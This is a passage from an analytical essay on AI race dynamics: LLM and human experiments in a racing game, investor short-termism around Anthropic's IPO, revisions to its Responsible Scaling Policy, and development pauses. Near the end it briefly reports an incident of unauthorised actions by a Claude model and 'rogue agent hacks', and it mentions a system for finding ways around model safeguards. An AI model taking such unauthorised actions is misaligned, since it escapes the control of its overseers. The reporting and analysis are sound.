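Some policies were more extreme than these averages. Two of the Gemini models always chose Unsafe at the 10% cap. GPT-5-nano chose it only 12% to 15% of the time at every cap, so it hardly responded to the risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at the lowest cap and almost never did at the highest, which is close to the most profitable policy for two identical players. But it played only against a copy of itself, so the game didn't test what it would do against a rival that took advantage of its restraint.

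People's play varied much more than any single model's. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar sequences of play. It found eleven common patterns, and human players appeared in all of them. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of sequences fell into three patterns, all mostly Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but over half of its sequences matched none of the patterns. The rival's last choice was the best predictor of what people would do next, but it did little to predict GPT-5.4-nano's next choice.

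A company might use a language model to simulate how its rivals would respond to a slowdown, but the result could depend largely on which model it chose. The simulated rivals would mostly hold back with GPT-5-nano and mostly race with Gemini. Running the same model many times wouldn't solve the problem, because the copies behave too much alike. A race can depend on its least cautious developer, and a simulation with little variety could easily leave that developer out.

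The models' choices also depended on the wording of the instructions. Pham and colleagues added a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had hardly predicted their play. If a company asked a model to predict a rival's choices and described the rival's chief executive as reckless, the model would therefore probably predict reckless choices, whatever the incentives.

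It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story around them, it chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story. The seven models may understand the game better, but their sensible-looking choices aren't enough to show that they do.

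Pham and colleagues also ran races among three, four and five copies of the two OpenAI models. As the group grew, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither rate rose steadily, as Gan's model would lead one to expect. However, these races can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor, because the payoffs changed too. The companies divide a fixed benefit in each round, so if all of them play Safe, each earns 0.33 points in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

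### Role-playing the race

Role-play games let players negotiate, deceive and change the rules, but they lack precise payoffs. The best-known example for AI is *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) described an early version after more than 30 test events with 3 to 70 participants. Typically, four teams represent technology companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China.

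*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. The companies usually raced, and cooperation was hard to achieve. The organisers consider international cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe. But "usually" reflects the facilitators' impressions, not a measured rate, and impressions of 43 different games can't show which conditions bring cooperation about. Showing that would require comparing otherwise similar games with and without a particular change, such as inspections.

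In the games, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, whereas many formal models assume a single winner. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The online experiment didn't allow any response this drastic.

The companies in these games also tended to stress safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Participants in the online experiment couldn't do this, because their rival saw every choice they made. If real companies behave like the role-players, their public commitments will be a poor guide to how much safety work they do.

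## Investors, spending and other sources of short time horizons

Unlike the players in these experiments, the chief executive of an AI company answers to investors, lenders, suppliers and employees who own shares, and many of them want results within months. This pressure may help explain the race, but it is easy to confuse with other reasons for refusing to slow down.

### What counts as short-termism

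Institutional short-termism means that an organisation rejects a choice its owners would prefer in the long run, because the people who decide have to show results sooner. Suppose an AI company could delay a product for extra testing, which would cost $100 million now and prevent a failure that would cost $150 million in three years. Owners who discount the future at 10% a year would want the delay, because preventing the failure is worth $113 million to them today. The company might still refuse, for any of four reasons.

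| Explanation | Why the company refuses | What would change its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional short-termism | The executive who decides earns a bonus on this quarter's profit | A bonus that depends on later results |
| An ordinary discount rate | The owners discount at 20% a year, so preventing the failure is worth only $87 million to them | A larger or earlier benefit |
| Fear of bankruptcy | The company has $80 million in cash and can't borrow more | A loan |
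| A bet on a distant prize | The delay lowers by one percentage point its chance of a prize worth $20 billion today | A rule that delays its rivals too |

The company acts against its owners' wishes only in the first case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also lists financial distress separately from competition and behavioural biases as a reason firms take the wrong amount of care. If the $150 million loss fell on strangers, refusing the delay would be an example of the hazard externality, and even very patient owners might refuse it.

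### Who would pay for a year's delay

Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, on terms that depend on what investors expect years ahead. The data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. If Anthropic reached every later milestone a year late but lost no customers to rivals, investors who discount at 10% a year would value it at $877 billion. It could still easily raise $50 billion, by selling 5.4% of itself instead of 4.9%. If investors decided that it had fallen behind for good and halved the valuation, it would have to sell 9.4%. Dependence on fundraising therefore discourages a company from slowing down alone much more than it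 discourages a slowdown by the whole industry.

Fear of imminent bankruptcy is a poor explanation for Anthropic's pace. The company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Once a company is listed, its share price changes every day and it has to report its finances every quarter. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported on the day of the listing that some investors were already asking about Anthropic's growth, because its revenue had risen by 47% in the third quarter after rising by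 144% in the second. A company that slowed down for a year might have to report several weak quarters in a row, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

The 9% loss from a pure one-year delay might not be unusual in this market. Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day and closed at just over $97, a fall of about 16% within hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Disappointed shareholders also can't easily replace the managers. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, a trust elects most of the board, and the directors must weigh profit against the company's public mission.

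Employees may be more influential than outside shareholders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) cites the filing's count of 1.77 billion shares available through options and 1.03 billion unvested stock units, the usual forms of staff equity. A 10% fall from the first day's closing price would reduce the value of this equity by about $27 billion, if the options' purchase prices are well below the market price. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, so most of their wealth depended on the later price.

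Staff can also leave. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. A pending sale of staff shares may have motivated some of them, though many may have acted out of loyalty or anger at the board. But a slowdown could help keep employees who worry about safety, as OpenAI's partial pause in August 2026 may have done.

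Contracts for computing power are harder to postpone. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The payments are spread over about two decades and equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay much of its cloud bill however little it uses, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

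But Anthropic has promised to pay for chips, and it can choose what to run on them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. During a slowdown it could use some of the research chips to serve more customers or do safety research. Its losses would depend mainly on how many customers left for better models from rivals that had not slowed down. According to Dina, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google owns about 14%. Both would lose as shareholders and perhaps also as suppliers, though Google would gain any customers who switched to its models.

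Some contracts are more flexible. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to the investor website InterCapital. Leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion during the notice period, compared with $15 billion for a full year. But flexibility is often expensive. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power, which it said cost significantly more than the same power under multi-year contracts. That spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. A company that expects to grow can save money by signing long contracts, but each one makes a later slowdown more expensive. Data-centre owners have a similar problem with electricity, which they often buy under contracts of ten years or more.

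Lenders collect the same interest however valuable the winner becomes, so unlike shareholders, they want steady income and care about a company's speed only if that income depends on it. In early June 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, though nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. The lenders would lose nothing if Anthropic slowed down but kept paying the rent. If it stopped paying, they would have a claim on ageing chips, with some protection because the chip designer Broadcom was to support the chips' resale value.

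The officials who would have to support an agreement also have short time horizons. Members of the US House of Representatives face voters every two years. A year's slowdown could lower share prices and halt construction projects before the next election, while nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though an estimated $1 of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. AI may be different, since voters who already fear it could reward a politician who slows it down.

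### How pressure changes spending

Corporate finance research offers good evidence that short-term pressure affects real decisions, but most of it predates the AI boom. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more in depth for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's long-term value. These answers are unusually frank, but a survey can't measure how much money the executives actually cut.

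Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, compared American companies that only just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that only just missed them. Companies so close to their forecasts should be much alike, but those that just met them had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterwards, probably because some managers cut research to meet the forecast. Managers who just missed also received lower pay. Terry estimated that the pressure to meet forecasts slows growth across the economy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year. In his model, the pressure also has the benefit of restraining managers who would otherwise waste money on projects they like.

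To separate the effect of listing on the stock market from any other differences between public and private companies, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied American companies that had all applied to list between 1985 and 2003. Some withdrew because the market happened to fall soon after they applied, which had little to do with the quality of their research. Patents from the companies that listed drew about 40% fewer citations, a common measure of a patent's importance, than patents from those that stayed private. The listed companies did not produce significantly fewer patents. Many of their best inventors left, and the companies bought more technology from outside.

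These studies suggest that a stock market listing would make an AI company race less hard in capability research. Research costs money now and pays off later, so managers under short-term pressure tend to cut it. If AI companies responded as the companies in these studies did, they would spend less on training the next generation of models.

The evidence applies better to safety work. Executives cut spending whose benefits investors can't see by the next report, and investors can see a new model more easily than a failure that testing prevented. Anthropic's investors also watch revenue growth more than profit, so its managers could feel pressure to release products early even while they protected the research budget. None of the three studies measured safety spending, so this is an inference. The founders' control may weaken the effect at Anthropic, since Bernstein found a smaller decline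 in innovation at companies whose managers were harder to dismiss.

### Does the impatience come from mortality?

A more ambitious explanation, called "mortality-weighted myopia", starts with human biology. It makes three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that evolution and the shortness of life make people impatient, that companies and governments amplify this impatience, and that society therefore spends far too little on preventing distant disasters.

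The argument begins with the claim that people avoid mental effort and rely on intuition. Psychologists have found many examples of this, but it explains hasty choices better than multibillion-dollar plans that a company's staff study for months. AI leaders have also thought about the danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

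Another claim is that people ignore remote dangers because their lives and careers are short. The evidence offered for this is hyperbolic discounting, in which someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Mortality can't easily explain that reversal, because the chance of dying is about the same on each of those days. The chance is also small. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying within a year, which would add only about 0.2 percentage points to a yearly discount rate. Careers may matter more, because an executive who has a 20% chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens afterwards has good reason to be impatient.

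Even great impatience matters less when the danger is close. The argument about short time horizons concerns disasters decades away, but many AI leaders expect dangerous systems within a few years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a disaster five years away still counts 62% as much as one today. Mortality might instead affect the race by making leaders who expect AI to cure diseases want it within their own lifetimes.

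The studies of earnings targets support the claim that institutions amplify individual impatience, but institutions can also make people more patient. A shareholder who plans to sell next year still benefits from profits expected in 2040 if the next buyer will pay more for the shares because of them. The argument itself includes exceptions, such as Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the Dutch water boards, which have planned for centuries.

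A company can also be short-sighted even if nobody in it is impatient. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Jeremy Stein, 1989) models managers who raise current earnings at the expense of later ones because investors use earnings to judge a company's prospects. Investors expect this and allow for it, so a manager who stopped would make the company look worse than it is. More patient shareholders would not necessarily solve the problem, because they would still have to judge the company by what outsiders can observe.

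Finally, the argument relies partly on how society spends its money. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost 400 times the $276 million that the National Institutes of Health allocated to the ethics of AI in medicine. But this compares a whole industry with one public programme in one field, and it leaves out what AI companies themselves spend on safety. The ratio also isn't evidence of impatience, because investors who care about profits in 2040 would put money into AI companies too. The evidence that institutions are short-termist is much stronger than the evidence that short-termism comes from biology.

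### Impatience or a bet on the prize

AI investors have been patient in some ways. They have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and still seem far from being able to cash out (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Anthropic's valuation also depended on revenue four years away. Investors may be accepting years of losses because they expect the winner to take most of an enormous market. If so, they want speed because they care about the distant future.

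Google and Meta are racing to develop AI even though they can pay for much of the research out of advertising profits and their founders have enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders. Fundraising pressure is therefore not necessary for racing, although it may make other companies race harder.

In September 2026 Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market that year, saying that the company needed the freedom to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business", according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. This suggests that he expected shareholders to make restraint harder. But in June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had described reports that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation, which could also explain the delay.

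Anthropic suggested a slowdown only days after it had filed confidentially to go public, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), and it still went ahead with its listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf accepts that Dario Amodei's worries about AI are sincere but concludes that they come second to his commercial ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The listing is good evidence that Amodei wanted the money but weaker evidence of impatience, because a company making a long and expensive bet also needs money.

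Anthropic's spending fits the bet better. It bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing power in the last full quarter before its listing, which a company trying to impress investors with its profits would be unlikely to do. But the purchase also supported revenue growth, which investors were watching, so it doesn't rule out short-term pressure. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without self-improving AI, and that most of its proposals for pacing the frontier would have to apply to the whole industry. Both points are consistent with a company that worries more about losing to its rivals than about a bad quarter.

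The two explanations become harder to tell apart as the prize gets closer. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated AI-driven progress. If the decisive stage of the race comes within two years, investors with two-year and twenty-year horizons may want the same thing.

Better evidence would come from checking whether companies cut safety testing just before dates unrelated to the state of the technology, such as financial reports, fundraising rounds or the days when staff shares vest. If they do, short-term pressure is probably the cause. Companies betting on the prize would instead cut testing when a rival was catching up, whatever the date. Researchers would need records of testing time and release decisions from several companies, because comparing only Anthropic and OpenAI could reflect many other differences between them.

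Companies' reactions to a common rule would also help show whether they are betting on the prize or are impatient for revenue. A rule that delayed every developer by a year would barely change each one's chance of winning, so a company betting on the prize should object to it far less than to slowing down alone. An impatient company would still object, because its revenue would arrive a year late. Leaders' public support for joint pacing is consistent with betting on the prize, but they risk little by supporting a rule that doesn't exist yet. Their lobbying on a specific bill with a start date would be better evidence.

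If impatience is the main cause, cooperation requires changes inside companies as well as an agreement between them. Boards could tie pay to results several years later, and governments could cover some of the early costs, such as computing power for safety research. If the bet is the main cause, these measures could backfire. Suppose racing adds five percentage points to a company's chance of winning $1 trillion in ten years. That extra chance is worth about $8 billion today to owners who discount at 20% a year, but about $31 billion to those who discount at 5%. More patient owners would therefore pay more to race, unless they also gave enough extra weight to later disasters. In that case, the solution would be to bind rivals to the same limit or divide the prize more evenly.

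Once companies have an agreement, patience instead helps them keep it, because patient companies care more about what they would lose later if rivals retaliated. Impatient companies may sign more readily when the limits start years later, because they give little weight to future sacrifices. A company could sincerely promise in 2026 to slow down in 2029, then find in 2029 that the sacrifice had become immediate.

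## Safety promises that weaken under competition

A company is time-inconsistent if it sincerely promises to slow down later but no longer wants to when the time comes. For example, a woman might decide in the evening to go running the next morning. The run will bring her 6 units of discomfort and, later, 10 units of better health, and she gives anything in the future half its weight. In the evening both effects are in the future, so the run is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and she sets an alarm. In the morning the discomfort is immediate and counts in full, so the run is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and she stays in bed.

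A high discount rate alone wouldn't make someone choose differently in the evening than in the morning. If she discounted at the same rate at every date, the discomfort and the benefit would shrink by the same proportion as she looked further ahead, and her choice would stay the same.

Timing further complicates an AI company's promise to pause. The company attracts safety-minded employees and earns trust from the day it makes the promise, but bears the cost only if a dangerous capability appears. Suppose the promise brings $300 million in goodwill now and carries a 25% chance of having to give up $1 billion in five years. The expected cost is $250 million, so the promise is worth making. If the capability does appear, the company has already received much of the goodwill, and keeping the promise is worthwhile only if breaking it would cost more than $1 billion.

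A pause can also become more expensive as a developer's revenue grows. Anthropic's revenue rose about 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters of 2026. Losing a tenth of a quarter's sales to a pause would have cost the company about $0.5 billion in the first quarter and $1.7 billion in the third.

### How Anthropic's commitment to pause changed

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards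 in place before reaching the next capability level. When it revised the policy in October 2024, Anthropic said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

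The two lists differ most on AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all its critical development work and publish regular reports on risk. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it can't guarantee how safe AI this advanced would be.

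Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a capability threshold, but its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the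 trials ended. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might not be able to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

The last of those reasons does little to answer the charge that Anthropic broke its promise. A company that can't build a safeguard can still stop training the model that needs it, and the original commitment covered that case. Anthropic also says it recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, but hoped governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed. The difficulty was therefore foreseeable, so this looks more like time inconsistency than an unlucky surprise.

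In Anthropic's defence, it always described the policy as open to revision, and it announced the change publicly instead of quietly ignoring the old rule. But the freedom to revise also made the commitment weak. Under version 3.0, the board can approve a change after consulting the trust that elects most of its members, and Anthropic may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Rivals considering slowing down because Anthropic had promised to could lose that assurance without notice.

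Some earlier revisions also loosened rules that had started to constrain Anthropic. In 2024 the company reported finishing a round of safety tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at that level didn't depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model.

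Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required a detailed argument about the risks of a model with harmful goals, and Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway. The timing of these changes fits time inconsistency, but a company that learned by applying its rules would also revise them when they began to matter.

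The old policy did affect behaviour where compliance was manageable. Anthropic built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and says it did so at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such documents. A voluntary policy can therefore spread good practices even if it doesn't bind its author. It is less helpful for pacing AI development, because Anthropic gave up the part of its promise that would have slowed it down.

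### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with narrower promises that depend on what its competitors do. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, keeps these promises in an appendix.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
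| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those rivals' safety, and delay until it does |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is when competition does the most damage. The first promise resembles the leader's role in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile. Once rivals are level, that profile requires them to hold back together. Anthropic promises to hold back in that case only if it has strong evidence about every relevant rival, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

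Both promises to delay also depend on what counts as highly capable. Under Anthropic's July definition, the threshold is met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. The second test would not be met if AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall pace constant. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found it hard to define. But a company that writes the definition, revises it and decides when a model meets it has a lot of control over when its promise applies.

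In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. Freedom to pause is useful if the company's leaders want to hold back, but it gives a rival little basis for predicting what those leaders will do.

Anthropic may also justify continuing by arguing that other developers' systems create much of the danger. If it relies heavily on this argument, its board and the trust must approve the decision, and it must publish a comparison with its competitors. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but it can still mislead when several companies use it. Suppose five developers each account for two percentage points of a 10% risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave a risk of 8%, and all five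 can continue on that basis.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

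One careless company can therefore weaken what several others have promised. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and a developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 3. A company with a clause like OpenAI's could drop from 8 to 4 if it judged that this added little risk, and others with the same clause could follow, though none would fall as low as 3. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, but that promise doesn't take effect if a rival is careless.

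OpenAI's Charter pledge to assist a safety-conscious rival close to AGI goes further than any of these clauses. The promise was easy to make in 2018, when OpenAI had almost no commercial business to give up. In practice, the pledge is dormant. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever judged a rival to meet the conditions, and it continues to compete with Anthropic, even though Anthropic has told investors that it might soon see AI dramatically speed up its own progress. The Charter names no outside judge to decide whether a rival qualifies.

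Even a credible promise by OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and start helping it could have mixed effects. The rival would have less reason to cut safety if it knew that OpenAI was about to stop competing. But it might also hurry to get close to AGI first, because it would then have OpenAI's help as well as its own lead.

### Whether restraint by one company slows the others

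Anthropic's argument against pausing alone assumes that careless rivals would keep developing AI. If those rivals would slow down in response, pausing first could be worthwhile.

Formal models differ on how rivals would respond to one developer's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors find that a credible commitment to restraint by one developer leads the others to slow down. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down, speed up or not react.

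If three equally advanced developers compete for a prize, and each also gets a payoff of 1 as long as there is no catastrophe, then one falling slightly behind has two opposing effects on the other two. Each leader is now in a more even contest with the other leader, so a head start raises its chance of winning by more than before, which encourages speed. But each leader is also more likely to win, so its expected payoff is higher and the same improvement in its chances is smaller relative to what it would lose in a catastrophe, which encourages caution.

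The size of the prize determines which effect is larger. The table uses Gan's formula to show the percentage by which arriving a month earlier raises a rival's expected payoff through better odds of winning the prize. In the last column, one developer has fallen back and has a 20% chance of winning, while the others have 40% each.

| Value of the prize | All three level | One has fallen back |
|---|---|---|
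| 1 | 1.25% | 1.29% |
| 3 | 2.50% | 2.45% |
| 12 | 4.00% | 3.72% |

With a prize of 1, the rivals have slightly more reason to hurry after one developer holds back. With a prize of 12, they have less. Near an even race, the general condition for rivals to slow down is

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the prize, B is what each developer will be worth without it, and N is the number of developers. With two developers the right side is zero, so any prize is enough. With three it is 3, with four it is 8, and with five it is 15. One company's restraint is therefore less likely to spread in a crowded field. Gan's main case has three developers and a prize of 3, exactly on the boundary, so a very small step back by one leaves the others' speed unchanged.

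This helps explain why the two results differ. Commitment works as Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors describe when one developer's restraint reduces what the others gain from speed. In Gan's model that gain can rise instead, because when a third competitor retreats, the contest between the remaining two becomes more worthwhile. The fixed pool of resources in Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors' model may also contribute to the difference. Neither model measures how large the prize is for real companies.

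In Gan's main case, rivals do slow down in response to much greater restraint. If one of three developers adopts the slow pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 56%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of this improvement comes from the restrained developer's own safer conduct, because the chance would fall to about 61% even if its rivals didn't react. Meanwhile, that developer's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%, which would discourage a company that cares about the prize from slowing down alone.

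Punishing developers that break their promises can also make those promises more reliable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends Han and colleagues' evolutionary model by letting developers choose whether to join a safety agreement. Only those that join and then cut corners face a penalty. The agreement also lets safe developers recognise those that openly stay out and respond to them. Safety becomes more common where it benefits the developers as a group. Where risk-taking is better for the group, it can still spread, because developers can decline to join without being punished.

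Anthropic's new policy has few penalties of this type. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that it explicitly doesn't treat as hard commitments, though it promises to report whether it meets them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its models' safeguards. This is evidence that a non-binding goal can motivate useful work, but it is a weak test of restraint because meeting the goal didn't require Anthropic to slow down.

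Public criticism may substitute for formal penalties. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. A company that depends on safety-minded recruits has reason to care about such opposition, but critics can't impose predictable penalties as a court or regulator could.

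### What companies have done alone

Anthropic has taken several steps since September 2026 without waiting for a common rule. That month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the case for pacing, and Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees, assess the company's safety practices and check that they work as described. Anthropic had started working with them by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

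Evaluators outside a company's management can make time inconsistency harder to hide, since they may notice the company weakening its safeguards under pressure before an accident happens. They can also provide some of the evidence about rivals that promises like those in Anthropic's appendix require, as long as the rivals host evaluators who can share their findings. But evaluating a company doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

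Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. The Race to the Top suits measures that attract staff without slowing development much. It suits a long pause less well, because a company that falls behind may lose customers and recruits to the rivals it hopes to influence.

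Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others' safety practices but speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even Anthropic's standards are too low. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei accepts.

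Companies have also paused training in response to accidents. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI. An accident gives a company its own reasons to stop, such as avoiding another embarrassing failure, so these pauses don't show that a company would slow down purely to protect others.

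The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a better test. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

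Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The six weeks refer only to the pause in the training run, during which Anthropic's research continues.

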